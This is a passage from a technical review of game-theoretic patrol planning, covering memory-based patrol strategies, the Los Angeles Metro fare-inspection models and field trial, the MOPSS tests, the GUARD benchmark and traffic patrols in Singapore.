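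They recommend choosing the mix with the highest entropy among all those with the required coverage. Entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each plan, measures how unpredictable the draw is. Finding this mix is intractable in general but fast for some kinds of patrol, and a case with nine targets, nine time steps and two patrollers took a few seconds. The method is a precaution for a defender who doesn't know what the attacker will see. It reduces what the attacker can infer from a glimpse of the patrol, but it doesn't guarantee the defender any particular payoff after that glimpse.

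### If the attacker waits for the right moment

An attacker who follows the patrol in real time doesn't have to choose before the shift, because he can wait until the patroller is far away and then strike. If attacks were instantaneous, he would always succeed, so these models assume that an attack takes time and that the patroller can stop it by arriving before it ends. The defender's payoff then depends on how soon the patroller will return to the target from her current position, which coverage numbers don't show.

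Yang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Patrol Security Game*, distinguish attackers who can see the patroller everywhere, only at their chosen target, or not at all. The attacker also decides how long to stay, gaining more the longer he does but incurring a penalty if caught. If there is no penalty and his rate of gain is constant, he stays until the patroller arrives. Against an attacker who can see the patroller everywhere, the defender should then minimize the patroller's longest expected travel time from one place to another, with each time weighted by the attacker's rate of gain at the destination. The resulting patrol is the best defense against the most damaging choice of time, place and duration, but only among patrols in which the next move depends on the current place alone.

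An attacker can gain a large advantage from seeing whether the patroller is at his target. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019), a patroller visits n locations from a central base, and each trip out or back takes one period. The attacker waits at one location and can tell whether she is there. If an attack takes two periods, he does best to start in the second period of her absence. A patroller who always left the base immediately would be at another location by then and couldn't return in time. She should therefore stay at the base an extra period about half the time.

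With ten locations, the patroller stops 2.6% of attacks, compared with 10% if the attacker couldn't see her. For large n, being visible reduces her success by a factor of four. Her strategy is the best defence against an attacker who watches one location, provided she remembers only her current location. Alpern and colleagues note that Lin (2019) showed in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* that recognizable patrollers need not be at a disadvantage if they follow fixed paths and vary their start times.

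### Why the patroller may need a memory

Choosing the next place from the current place alone can be a poor strategy against an attacker who sees every move. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three places, where the patroller can stay or move to either of the others, and an attack takes two moves. If she chooses uniformly at random each time, she stops 5/9 of attacks, or about 56%.

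The patroller does better if her choice depends only on the time. On even-numbered moves she chooses between A and C, and on odd-numbered moves between B and C, taking C with probability 0.38 each time. An attack on A or B leaves her one chance to stop it, which she takes with probability 0.62. An attack on C leaves her two chances, and she misses both with probability 0.62², or 0.38. She therefore stops 62% of attacks on any of the three places, which is the best possible result.

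Brázdil and colleagues proved that a patroller with a finite memory can always get as close as she likes to the best possible protection. This holds against an attacker who knows her strategy, sees all her moves and strikes whenever he likes, but can't predict her random choices. Remembering any fixed number of her most recent locations isn't always enough for optimal protection. Computing a near-optimal strategy can take exponential time.

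Kůr, Musil and Řehák (2025), in *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, describe three targets around a central point. Each trip between the centre and a target takes one time unit, and an attack takes six. If the patroller visits the targets in order, she returns to each after six units and stops every attack. To do this, she has to remember at the centre which target she visited last. Without memory, the best she can do is choose each target with probability 1/3. The attacker then waits until she leaves the centre for another target. She has two more chances to choose his target before the attack ends, so she stops only 5/9 of attacks.

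The algorithm sets how much memory the patroller needs at each place. It starts with none, improves the strategy, adds memory where this seems useful, and repeats as long as the result gets better. It assumes an attacker who sees each move as it begins and knows what the patroller remembers. Each strategy provides a calculated level of protection against this attacker, but it may not be the best available because the algorithm is a heuristic.

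Memory also helps the patroller when the attacker can't see what she remembers. John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026), in *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, consider a corridor with four places. A patroller who chooses her direction afresh at each place takes 4.17 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen place. One who remembers her direction can sweep from end to end, which reduces the average to 2.61. They proved that adding hidden states, such as a remembered direction, never makes the best available patrol worse against an attacker who sees only her current place. In the corridor, hiding her direction gives little protection against an attacker who has seen her last two positions, since he can work out which way she is going.

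Other hidden information may be harder to infer. In *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026), the attacker can see a drone's current and past positions, but not its remaining energy.

*Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) uses "robust" in a narrower sense. The attacker may know the patrol policy but never the patroller's current position, so he can choose the worst location for her but can't time his arrival. If travel takes no time, she should divide her effort in inverse proportion to how quickly she finds attackers at each location. With detection rates of one and two per hour, she should spend two thirds of her effort at the first location and one third at the second, so that she takes an average of 1.5 hours to find an attacker at either. When travel takes time, the paper studies patrols that repeat in a cycle,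 which an attacker who saw her leave could exploit.

The states in Delle Fave and colleagues' model already include the time, which can sometimes replace memory. A patroller circling Kůr and colleagues' three targets on schedule could tell from the clock which target came next. The clock is not enough if she chooses at random whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise. At time 3, she is back at the centre after visiting either target 2 or target 3. If her orders came from dividing the probabilities of her moves, she would go to each with probability one half, so half the time she would return to the target she had just left.

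Delays cause the same difficulty even on a fixed route. Suppose an incident holds the patroller at target 2 for two extra time units. By the time she returns to the centre, target 1 is next by the clock, although she hasn't been to target 3. If she follows the clock, target 3 goes 12 time units without a visit. If she remembers which targets she has visited and goes to target 3 next, the longest gap is 8.

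Kůr and colleagues' model assumes fixed travel times, so it leaves out such delays. The defender could add the last target visited to each state of the patrol MDP, which would triple the number of states in this example. She would still have to plan for an attacker who can respond differently to every sequence of moves he sees, so the linear program with one constraint for each attack would no longer be enough.

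## Fitting the model to fare inspection in Los Angeles

Fare inspection suits the simpler kind of model, in which the attacker makes one choice before he meets a patrol. The Los Angeles Metro Rail system had no gates or turnstiles. Passengers had to buy a ticket before boarding, and officers from the county sheriff's department checked tickets on trains and at stations. By the time a passenger saw an officer in his carriage, it was too late to buy a ticket. About 300,000 people rode the system each day, and consultants estimated in 2007 that fare evasion cost it $5.6 million a year.

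### TRUSTS and its fixed schedules

*TRUSTS* (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems; Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) describes software that draws a random inspection schedule for each patrol unit every day. The software represents the timetable as a network in which each point is a station at a particular time. Each link is either a train ride to the next stop or a wait at the same station. A linear program calculates how often units should use each link, much as in the patrol MDP, except that every action succeeds.

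Turning these frequencies into usable schedules took two corrections. The basic program limited only the average length of a patrol, so with a one-hour limit it could pair a two-hour patrol with one that ended as soon as it began. Yin and colleagues prevented this by giving each starting time its own copy of the network, cut off at the time the shift has to end. The highest-revenue schedules also moved officers around too much. They averaged between 19 and 27 switches in a four-hour shift, counting changes of train and moves between train and station checks. A small penalty for each switch brought the average below ten on all four lines and reduced revenue by no more than 3%.

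Officers first tried the schedules on the Red line in January 2012. In two four-hour patrols on separate days, they checked 851 fares, cited 41 evaders and arrested three people for felonies. They made all the switches, but the arrests cut both patrols slightly short.

Interruptions were the main weakness of TRUSTS. Delle Fave and colleagues report that interruptions disrupted four of five trials. Officers who missed a train often abandoned the whole schedule because TRUSTS had no instructions for that case.

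### Riders as attackers

Jiang, Delle Fave and their colleagues had to describe the Metro in terms of the patrolling game to replace the fixed schedules with policies that allow for delays.

| Part of the model | On the Los Angeles Metro |
|---|---|
| State | A unit's station and the time, plus any history it needs, such as when the shift began |
| Action | Check fares on a train, or at a station for a set time |
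| Interruption | With probability η, a check overruns and the unit inspects no fares during the delay |
| Attacker type | All riders who make the same trip at the same time |
| Attacker's choice | Buy a ticket or evade |
| Rewards for other duties | Zero |

The number of attacker types ranges from 19,559 on the Green line to 46,630 on the Blue line. The sheriff's department had only hourly counts of people boarding and leaving, and many patterns of trips would fit those counts. Yin and colleagues chose the pattern that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the types' shares. This keeps any type's share from being close to zero unless the counts require it.

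The model assumes that riders know how likely they are to meet an inspector and care only about their average cost. Yin and colleagues defended the first assumption with a survey in which more than 82% of riders used the system at least three days a week. A ticket cost $1.50. The fine could be as high as $200, but officers sometimes gave warnings instead, so the model uses $100. If officers catch an evader with probability q on a given trip, the expected fine is $100q, so evading is cheaper than buying a ticket when q is below 1.5%.

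A check's detection rate for each type of rider is the share of those riders it reaches. Suppose a train carries 150 passengers and a unit checks three a minute for ten minutes. It reaches 30 of them, so the detection rate is 20%. If a unit makes this check one day in ten, q is 2%, the expected fine is $2 and the rider buys a ticket. If it does so one day in twenty, q is 1%, the expected fine is $1 and the rider evades.

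The defender tries to maximize total revenue from tickets and fines. The system receives whatever a rider pays, so the game is zero-sum. Expected revenue from each rider is the smaller of $1.50 and $100q, where q is the rider's chance of being inspected. Raising q above 1.5% on a route adds no revenue, so the program moves any spare checks to routes where q is below that.

### One fine for each trip

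Under this model, payoffs aren't separable, because an evader pays only one fine on a trip however many officers check him. Suppose two units each board the same train on 1.3% of days, and each can check 60% of the passengers. If they never board on the same day, q is 2 × 1.3% × 60% = 1.56%, and the rider buys a ticket. If they always board together, they can check every passenger, but only on 1.3% of days. The expected fine falls from $1.56 to $1.30, and the rider evades.

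The linear program uses only the probabilities of each unit's moves, which are the same in both cases. It adds up the detection rates even when the total for one day exceeds 100%, so in the example it counts 120% of the passengers as checked on days when both units board. It calculates q as 1.56% in both cases and predicts revenue of $1.50, although the real revenue is $1.30 if the units always board together. In effect, the program lets officers fine the same person more than once on a trip. A single unit can cause the same error if it stays on a quiet train after checking everyone and some passengers are counted again.

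The program may overestimate a plan's revenue but never underestimates it, and it considers every plan the department could carry out. Its optimal value is therefore an upper bound on what any plan can earn. The department can simulate the policy the program produces and compare its revenue with this bound. If the bound is $1.40 a rider and the policy earns $1.39, no other plan can earn more than a cent extra per rider.

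### Whether the plans come with a guarantee

Brotcorne, Escalona and colleagues (2021) objected in *Fare inspection patrols scheduling in transit systems using a Stackelberg game approach* that the earlier methods give no guarantee of how close their schedules are to the best possible. The research proposal *Patrolling strategies to avoid fare evasion in public transportation systems* describes the quality of both earlier methods' solutions as unknown.

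The published results don't support the stronger version of this objection. Yin and colleagues' schedules for a single unit on a four-hour patrol earned 96.5% of the upper bound on the Blue line, 97.0% on the Red, 98.5% on the Gold and 99.5% on the Green. Jiang and colleagues reported that their MDP policies earned more than 99% in every setting they tested. Their results were probably closer to the bound partly because they assumed that officers check three passengers a minute instead of ten, which makes it harder to count anyone twice.

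These percentages apply to the timetables and passenger numbers in the tests. The gap could be larger on another railway, although an operator could measure it in the same way. Brotcorne and colleagues' method has no advance guarantee either. They too calculate an upper bound for each case and measure how far their schedules fall short of it.

The more important criticism from Brotcorne and colleagues concerns the detection rates. Yin and colleagues assumed that officers moving through a train don't check the same passenger twice, so a unit that checks 40% of passengers on each of two legs reaches 80% of those who ride both. Brotcorne and colleagues assumed that officers choose passengers at random on each leg. A passenger then escapes both checks with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the unit reaches only 64%. If officers do sometimes repeat checks, the earlier simulations overstate revenue,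 and the 99% figure is too favourable.

For each leg, the formula that Brotcorne and colleagues describe as exact gives the probability that officers check at least one opportunistic passenger of a given type. A passenger deciding whether to pay would weigh their own risk of being checked, which the formula doesn't give. If three opportunistic passengers of the same type travel together and officers check 2% of the people on board, each has a 2% risk, but the chance that officers check at least one of them is almost 6%.

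They tested their method on the Blue line with up to 11 patrols and fines of 25 or 50 times the fare. With one patrol and the lower fine, the bound was as much as 14.2% higher than the revenue from the schedules. The gap was at most 1.19% when there were enough patrols to keep evasion at or below 5%. With the higher fine, five patrols choosing among about 200 joint schedules kept evasion to at most 3.4%. With the lower fine, the operator needed nine patrols to keep it below 5%. They assumed that at most about 40% of passengers on any trip would consider evading, so these evasion rates aren't comparable with those from the Los Angeles model, where every rider would evade if it were cheaper.

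### What delays do to revenue

Jiang and colleagues simulated six units on three-hour patrols of the Red line, with each delay lasting ten minutes. They compared the MDP policy with TRUSTS schedules, to which they added one of two rules for an interrupted unit: return to base, or choose at random from the available actions for the rest of the shift. They ran each plan 100,000 times and let simulated riders respond to how often officers checked them.

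| After a delay, the unit | Fall in revenue as η rises from 0 to 25% | Evasion when η is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the MDP policy | 3.6% | Barely higher than without delays |
| Chooses actions at random | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| Abandons its schedule | 75.4% | 74.3% |

Without delays, evasion under the TRUSTS schedules was 11.2%. In other comparisons with six units on the same line, revenue under the MDP policy fell by 4.7% instead of 3.6%, which makes little difference to the contrast.

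Delays on only 5% of checks can raise evasion to 74.3% for two reasons. First, a shift contains many checks. If a unit makes 12, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, and a unit that goes home after a delay misses all its remaining checks. Second, an efficient plan keeps many riders just above the 1.5% threshold, so a moderate loss of coverage can change many riders' decisions at once.

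Revenue falls less sharply than evasion rises because a rider whose expected fine drops from $1.50 to $1.20 still pays $1.20 on average. With η at 5%, abandonment earned 73.5% as much as the MDP policy even though most riders were evading. A zero-sum model therefore protects the defender from a sudden loss of revenue but not from a sudden rise in evasion.

The evasion figures also leave out riders who are nearly indifferent between paying and evading. Jiang and colleagues counted a rider as an evader only if his expected fine was at least $0.20 below the fare. Delle Fave and colleagues repeated the figures but described the threshold as the full $1.50 fare. In the earlier tests of TRUSTS on the Red line, 45% to 50% of riders had an expected fine within $0.20 of the fare, so the choice of threshold could considerably change the evasion rate.

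Jiang and colleagues estimated that abandoning schedules would cost the Metro $2.4 million a year compared with the MDP policy. The estimate is rough because it assumes that 6% of riders are potential evaders and applies the Red line result for 5% delays to the whole system.

The comparison favours the MDP policy because the simulated delays follow exactly the probabilities it was designed for, and because the alternatives are crude. Jiang and colleagues describe abandoning the schedule as common practice in the field, but they didn't test having the officer take the next train and rejoin her schedule at a later stop.

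Longer delays had a similar effect. With η at 10%, lengthening each delay from 5 to 25 minutes lowered revenue by 3.6% under the MDP policy and by 14.4% under random recovery. The longer delay made no difference under abandonment, because the unit had already stopped patrolling.

The policy was also robust on the other lines. As η rose from 0 to 25%, revenue fell by 2.8% on the Blue line, 0.9% on the Gold and 0.1% on the Green. Evasion rose by 4.6, 1.9 and 0.1 percentage points respectively, compared with 5.2 points on the Red line.

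### More units and longer run times

Adding units raised revenue and made it less sensitive to delays. With η at 10%, the Red line earned $0.65 a rider with two units and $1.37 with six. When η rose from 0 to 25%, revenue fell by 13.2% with three units but by only 0.4% with nine.

A rough count of fare checks explains this pattern. At three passengers a minute, a unit can make 540 checks in three hours, and the Red line has about 150,000 riders a day. Two units can therefore check at most 0.72% of riders, which limits revenue to $0.72 per rider. Three units can check 1.08%, still below the 1.5% needed to make everyone pay, so every check lost to a delay reduces revenue. Nine units can check 3.24%, so they can lose some checks and still keep the chance of inspection above 1.5% for most riders.

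Delle Fave and colleagues also measured how long the linear program took to solve for three units on three-hour patrols. No run took more than an hour. With η at 10%, the slowest of ten runs took 2.4 minutes for the Green line, 4.3 for the Red, 14.0 for the Blue and 24.3 for the Gold. Solution time depended mainly on the number of states and rider types. Cases with delays took less time than cases without them.

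### When nobody knows how long delays will last

In the simulations, the researchers chose the delay probability and length themselves. Before the later 21-day field trial they knew neither. Delle Fave and colleagues considered a model with continuous time but judged it too difficult to compute. They used the following procedure instead:

1. Divide the first 30 minutes of possible delay into five intervals of six minutes, and draw one delay length from each. Together with a probability for each length, these define one MDP.
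2. Repeat this to create many MDPs, and find the best policy for each.
3. Simulate every policy on all the MDPs, including those it wasn't designed for.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest revenue is highest.

The table shows how the last step works, using invented revenues per rider for three policies.

| | Mostly short delays | Mixed delays | Mostly long delays | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | $1.42 | $1.30 | $1.05 | $1.05 |
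| Policy B | $1.38 | $1.34 | $1.18 | $1.18 |
| Policy C | $1.25 | $1.26 | $1.22 | $1.22 |

The procedure selects policy C, although policy B has a higher average. If the department thought long delays unlikely, it would do better with B.

Like RECON, this method plans for the worst case, but it considers only the MDPs in the sample. A pattern of delays outside the sample could reduce revenue further. The method also chooses only among policies that are each best for one sampled MDP, so it might miss a policy that is best for none of them but has a higher minimum revenue across the sample.

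Real delays don't match the five sampled lengths exactly. When an officer reported a delay, her phone application found the state closest to her actual location and time and showed the actions planned from there. For delays of more than 30 minutes, the plan was to generate a new schedule.

### More realistic passengers

The assumption that riders know q precisely is hard to defend near the threshold. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year on a route where q is 1.5% will meet an inspector about 7.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with about six times if q were 1.2%. He can't reliably judge from a year of his own trips whether evasion pays, although he may also hear from other passengers. Brotcorne and colleagues suggest planning for passengers who misjudge the probability of inspection, and note that other factors, such as service quality, may also influence evasion.

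Passengers may also change their route. TRUSTS models each line separately, with riders who always make the same trip. In *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks* (2014), Correa, Harks and colleagues let passengers choose a route as well as whether to pay. An evader might accept a slower journey to avoid a heavily inspected line, so moving officers to that line could shift evasion elsewhere instead of reducing it. The paper studies operators who can set only inspection probabilities and those who can also set fares.

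*Incentive-compatible public transportation fares with random inspection* (2022) also considers fares and inspections together. Its model spreads inspectors along a line, and each inspection selects one passenger at random from everyone passing the inspection point. A passenger is therefore less likely to be inspected where the line is crowded, unless the operator adds inspectors there.

Restricting where officers check tickets can make the calculation easier. In *Fare inspection patrolling under in-station selective inspection policy*, Escalona, Brotcorne and colleagues consider checking only passengers who are leaving stations. A passenger leaves the system once, so the model no longer has to combine the chances of being caught on several legs. Their program is linear, and every set of inspection frequencies it produces corresponds to schedules that officers can carry out. They applied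 it to a whole network with 33,048 links and measured how far revenue from the schedules fell short of the best possible. They also simulated drawing schedules each day to estimate how long it would take for actual inspection frequencies to match the planned ones. However, officers no longer check fares while riding trains.

In *Spot-fare inspection in urban bus transportation systems*, Escalona, Brotcorne and colleagues have inspectors choose some buses and check everyone on board. The paper models inspections both with and without an interruption to the bus schedule. Passengers decide whether to evade the fare and which route to take based on the inspection frequencies they have observed.

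These models still have to define a successful inspection plan. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of how inspectors' visibility affects detection, measures efficiency by the number of evaders caught per unit of inspection time. It notes that checking the most passengers doesn't necessarily catch the most evaders. The Los Angeles model maximizes revenue rather than the number of passengers checked or evaders caught. A plan that persuaded every rider to buy a ticket would catch nobody but would earn the full $1.50 from each rider.

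## Testing the patrol plans on working trains

In July and August 2013, Delle Fave and colleagues tested their patrol plans over 21 weekdays on the Los Angeles Blue line, which has 22 stations. Each day, the sheriff's department picked two officers at random to check fares for up to two hours. On 11 days the officers followed a game-theoretic plan computed with the linear program for fare inspection. On the other 10 they followed a random plan, which gave every action available at a given place and time the same probability. The researchers didn't tell the officers which kind of plan they had. Officers patrolled for 855 minutes under the game-theoretic plans and 765 under the random ones.

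According to Delle Fave and colleagues, most security agencies that randomize without game theory use uniform random plans. Such a plan is as likely to send officers to an almost empty station as to a crowded one. A fixed TRUSTS schedule would also have been a natural comparison, but the department had seen those schedules break down and advised against testing them again.

Both kinds of plan in the trial were policies for the same patrol MDP, so both included instructions for officers running late. The trial therefore compares two ways of choosing where to patrol. It can't show how much officers gain from a contingency plan, because they had one every day.

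### New orders by phone

The officer leading the team carried a smartphone that showed the day's route as a list of train checks and station checks. After a delay, the officer pressed a button to get a new route starting from the team's current location and time. The policy had no states for a moving train, so officers delayed on board had to get off at the next station before requesting a new route.

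Officers could also override the plan. If they thought they were in a poor place to check fares, they could go somewhere better and request a new route from there. The researchers allowed this because they expected officers to leave an unproductive route anyway.

Officers used the application to ask for new orders after a delay 17 times under the game-theoretic plans and 16 times under the random ones, or about once every 49 minutes. (Delle Fave and colleagues give a total of 18 for the game-theoretic plans, but their daily counts add up to 17.) Delays occurred on 18 of the 21 days. All came from officers writing citations or helping people, and they lasted 12 minutes on average and 20 at most. Trains ran roughly every six minutes, so an average delay would have made an officer on a fixed schedule miss about two trains.

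These counts leave out the most serious interruption, on the sixth day of game-theoretic plans, when the officers made two arrests and the patrol ended after 10 minutes. The application can redirect a team that is free to continue, but it can't recover the rest of a shift lost to an arrest. The early counts may also be too low. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports that officers took several days to understand that they could update their schedules without asking the dispatcher for a new one.

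### More passengers, but the same share of evaders

Delle Fave and colleagues divided the patrols into 30-minute segments and compared the averages. They defined captures as the sum of warnings, citations and arrests.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic plans | Random plans |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
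| Captures per passenger checked | 16.0% | 15.7% |

Officers made 63% more captures under the game-theoretic plans, but they also checked 59% more passengers. The share of checks that led to a capture, calculated in the last row from the first two, was therefore almost the same under both kinds of plan. The averages imply about 2,760 checks under the game-theoretic plans and 1,550 under the random ones. With samples of that size, chance could easily produce a difference of one percentage point, so the observed difference of 0.3 points is no evidence that either kind of plan was better at finding evaders.

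The model's plans send officers more often to busy trains and stations, where they find more evaders because they meet more people. The plans don't target places where evasion is unusually common, because the model treats all riders as equally willing to evade. Even with the delays, officers checked 3.2 passengers a minute under the game-theoretic plans, compared with two a minute under the random plans. The higher rate is close to the three a minute assumed in the simulations.

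The researchers assumed that only 6% of riders were potential evaders when they estimated what abandoned schedules would cost the Metro. The 16% share in the trial suggests that this was too low, at least for the Blue line at the hours they tested.

The share also casts doubt on the model's assumption that riders pay only when evasion would cost more. The team checked about 205 passengers a day over the whole trial. By itself, it could have kept the chance of inspection at the model's 1.5% threshold for fewer than 14,000 of the system's 300,000 riders. Yet 84% of the passengers it checked had valid tickets. The department's ordinary patrols may account for some of this, but many riders probably pay out of habit or honesty, or because they overestimate the risk of a fine.

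### When officers overrode the plan

Officers overrode the random plans on 8 of 10 days, once on each of those 8 days, and never overrode the game-theoretic plans. If overrides had nothing to do with the kind of plan, the chance of all eight falling on random-plan days would be about 1 in 4,500.

Delle Fave and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were mostly satisfied with the game-theoretic plans. They also argue that it makes the comparison stricter, because the random plans benefited from the officers' own knowledge of the line. That benefit was probably small, since officers used that knowledge at most once a day and may have lost time travelling to the new location.

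The overrides also raise a doubt about the blinding. Officers didn't know which plan they had, but they could evidently recognize a poor one. A team that thinks its route is pointless may check fares less energetically, which could explain some of the difference in passengers checked. The trial could not separate the route's direct effect from its effect on the officers' effort.

The patrol MDP does not model overrides, a kind of execution uncertainty in which officers change their route because of what they see on the spot. Delle Fave and colleagues propose extending the MDP to include them.

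### How reliable the comparison is

The difference in captures is large. Delle Fave and colleagues found it statistically significant at the 5% level, along with the differences in warnings, citations and passengers checked. Their test gave longer segments more weight, because some patrols didn't divide evenly into half hours, and treated the segments as independent.

They defend this by pointing out that officers never check the same rider twice and move to new places within each half hour. But segments from the same patrol still share a team, a day, a time of day and a plan. If the trains are unusually full one morning, every segment from that morning will show more checks. Dividing the patrols into half hours gives about 58 segments, including the short ones. If results from the same patrol had a correlation of 0.5, for example, those 58 segments would contain about as much information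 as 31 independent ones. An analysis with one result per patrol would have avoided the problem, but it would have had only 21 observations.

How plans were assigned to days is also unclear. Delle Fave and colleagues write in one place that the team received one type of plan each week, but in a footnote they describe pairs of days at identical times, with the game-theoretic plan always on the first day and the random plan on the second. Neither arrangement assigns plans to days at random. The two patrols in a pair lasted the same number of minutes in only four of the ten pairs. Averaging per half hour corrects for length, but not for any difference in passenger numbers during the extra minutes.

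More importantly, the trial did not compare the game-theoretic plans with posting officers at the busiest stations. Since the plans did better by reaching more people, fixed posts in the most crowded places might have done as well or better. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left the comparison out because they had too little time and because fixed posts become predictable. The department had joined the trial largely because it wanted effective randomization.

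This is a good reason not to adopt fixed posts permanently, but it doesn't help explain the results of a trial that ended before passengers could learn anything. A simpler plan could also stay unpredictable by choosing trains and stations at random, with probabilities proportional to their passenger numbers. If that plan had produced as many captures as the game-theoretic one, the department would not have needed to solve a game. In the trial, the game-theoretic plans did better than a random plan that ignored crowds, which is a fairly weak comparison.

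### Riders who had no time to learn

Delle Fave and colleagues accept that riders couldn't have learned their chances of meeting an inspector from 21 days of patrols that each lasted two hours or less. They therefore describe the trial as a test of a maximin plan, which doesn't depend on riders observing the patrols and in a zero-sum game is the same as the Stackelberg plan.

However, the maximin guarantee concerns revenue from tickets and fines, while the trial counted captures, which fall if a plan persuades more people to buy tickets. A high number of captures indicates success only while riders haven't reacted to the plan. The trial therefore provides evidence about how many people a patrol can reach, but almost none about deterrence.

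A longer trial with the same design wouldn't measure deterrence either. Both kinds of plan ran on one line within a few weeks, so regular passengers who noticed more inspections would have responded to the mixture. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to run each plan on its own line, or alone for a long period. They would also need enough teams to make inspection a real risk, and a separate survey of how many passengers have tickets.

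Delle Fave and colleagues suggest a controlled experiment lasting about a year to see how riders react. They add that security agencies usually avoid long experiments because these interfere with the daily work of protecting the system.

### Tests against terrorism and crime

The fare inspection plans were one part of a larger system called MOPSS (Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System). MOPSS uses a separate game for each threat (fare evasion, terrorism and crime) and sends the schedules to officers' phones. Delle Fave and colleagues tested the counter-terrorism part during a one-day exercise with 80 security personnel in 14 teams, who patrolled ten stations of one Metro line.

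The exercise compared schedules by human experts with schedules by MOPSS. Teams followed the human schedules from 9 a.m. to noon and the MOPSS schedules from 1 to 4 p.m., patrolling for a combined 450 minutes in each session. In a third session, at a busier time of day, they followed MOPSS schedules for twice as many minutes.

Both schedules contained 24 patrols by single teams and 6 by teams working together, but they differed in where the teams went. The human planners gave each station 45 minutes and let the teams decide which level of the station to patrol, so teams sometimes ended up on the same level. MOPSS assigned the levels too, and sent the most heavily armed teams to the most important stations. The human planners needed a full day to produce their schedule, which suggests the software could save a lot of work during a long alert.

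Security experts at each station rated 11 statements about security from 0 to 6 every half hour, without knowing which schedule was in use. Average ratings were higher for MOPSS on all 11 statements, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. Those four were general statements, for instance about whether the patrols gave a strong feeling of safety.

This is modest evidence. The experts judged how the patrols looked, since nobody attacked the stations. MOPSS was always tested second, after the teams had practised for a morning. Each schedule also covered only one session, so the experts could not judge whether MOPSS would be harder to predict over several weeks.

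The published accounts of the exercise disagree on what happened. A two-page abstract by Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014), also called *Security Games in the Field*, reports 23 teams, two sessions and 12 statements rated from 0 to 5. There, MOPSS did not score higher on one statement, about whether the schedule had kept officers from taking or completing an action. The researchers explain that the experts could hardly judge this without seeing the schedules. The longer account has only 11 statements and doesn't mention that one, which was the most relevant to execution uncertainty.

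The test against crime was smaller still. Two teams of two officers each patrolled seven stations for two hours on two days, using schedules from a model of criminals who look for opportunities as they travel. The officers wrote five citations and made two arrests. Delle Fave and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it showed that officers could easily follow the schedules. There was no comparison group, so the seven incidents can't show whether the schedules reduced crime or led officers to more of it than usual.

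### Simulated games built from real data

Field trials are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compare planning methods on simulated games. Realistic games are hard to build because agencies don't disclose their estimates of each target's value. The MOPSS researchers, for example, had agreed with the sheriff's department not to publish the payoffs from the counter-terrorism exercise.

*GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution with software that builds patrolling games from public data. One set of games uses tracking records of elephants in national parks in Cameroon and Namibia, where rangers patrol against poachers. Another uses a street map of part of Manhattan, with hospitals, schools and power equipment as targets. Each target's value depends on its type and on how many people live nearby.

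Testers can supply their own map data and choose the number of patrols, their bases and the length of the game. They can also set how long a patrol must stay at a target to protect it, whether it has to return to base, and what each step costs. The games can be zero-sum or non-zero-sum, and a patrol may cover one target or several.

Krever and colleagues argue that random payoffs make the defender's problem look too easy. They prove that if both players have n options and all payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the defender can expect 1 − 1/(n + 1) from the best pure strategy. With 100 options, that is about 0.99 out of 1, so she has almost no reason to randomize.

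Their experiments mostly support this. In a Manhattan game where patrols could cover several targets, the defender's payoff was −0.41 and her optimal plan mixed 14 options. When they replaced the target values with random ones, her payoff rose to −0.01 and her optimal plan used only one. The results were less clear for the elephant games, where random target values in the corresponding game lowered her payoff slightly, from −0.21 to −0.25, although she again needed far fewer options.

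This is a reason to be cautious about the tests of RECON and HUNTER described earlier, which also used random payoffs. Those payoffs came from different distributions, so the sizes of the errors may differ, but the tests don't show how either method would perform on a real map with realistic target values.

GUARD can't test how patrol plans handle interruptions, because it has no setting for delays and every move the defender plans succeeds. Requiring a longer stay at each target doesn't reproduce an unexpected delay, because the defender knows about the longer stay in advance and can plan the route around it.

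Adding delays to GUARD would take more than an extra setting. One of its two formats lists every complete path a patrol might take, and Krever and colleagues report that a game with 11 time steps can have more than a million paths. A two-hour patrol on the Blue line would have 20 steps if each lasted six minutes to match the trains. Delays would multiply the number of paths further, so a benchmark for interrupted patrols would probably have to use the probabilities of individual moves, as the patrol MDP does.

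## Adapting the model to traffic policing, street crime and wildlife protection

The patrol model fits fare inspection fairly well, but other kinds of policing may violate its assumptions. A defender can ask six questions to find out which assumptions fail.

| Question | Answer for fare inspection in Los Angeles |
|---|---|
| Who commits to a plan? | The sheriff's department, which draws each day's orders from a fixed policy |
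| Who observes it? | Regular riders, who may learn roughly how often officers check fares |
| What is a target? | A trip on a particular train |
| Do payoffs add up move by move? | Almost, but a rider pays only one fine however many officers check him |
| What interrupts the plan? | Citations, arrests and requests for help |
| Can anyone measure how often? | Yes. Officers logged 33 delays in 21 days |

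The most important question is whether anyone observes the frequency of patrols and adapts to it. If nobody adapts, the defender has no opponent to outguess and may not need to randomize.

### Traffic patrols in Singapore

Police in Singapore, a country with 965,192 vehicles, recorded 330,909 traffic violations in 2012. *STREETS* (Brown, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2014) describes software for planning traffic patrols in the central business district. The software uses the same kind of MDP as the fare inspection plans. A state is an intersection and a time, and an action is to drive down one of the roads leading from that intersection. Congestion or a red light may delay the patrol car.

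The model divides drivers into 10,346 types, each of which uses one stretch of road at one time of day. Drivers know how often police patrol that stretch. They always break the law if police never come, obey more often as coverage rises, and always obey above a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, for example, drivers would obey 40% of the time if police patrolled on 4% of days, and 30% of the time if delays cut coverage to 3%. Small losses of coverage therefore have small effects, whereas a fare evader in the Los Angeles model switches completely to paying at 1.5%.

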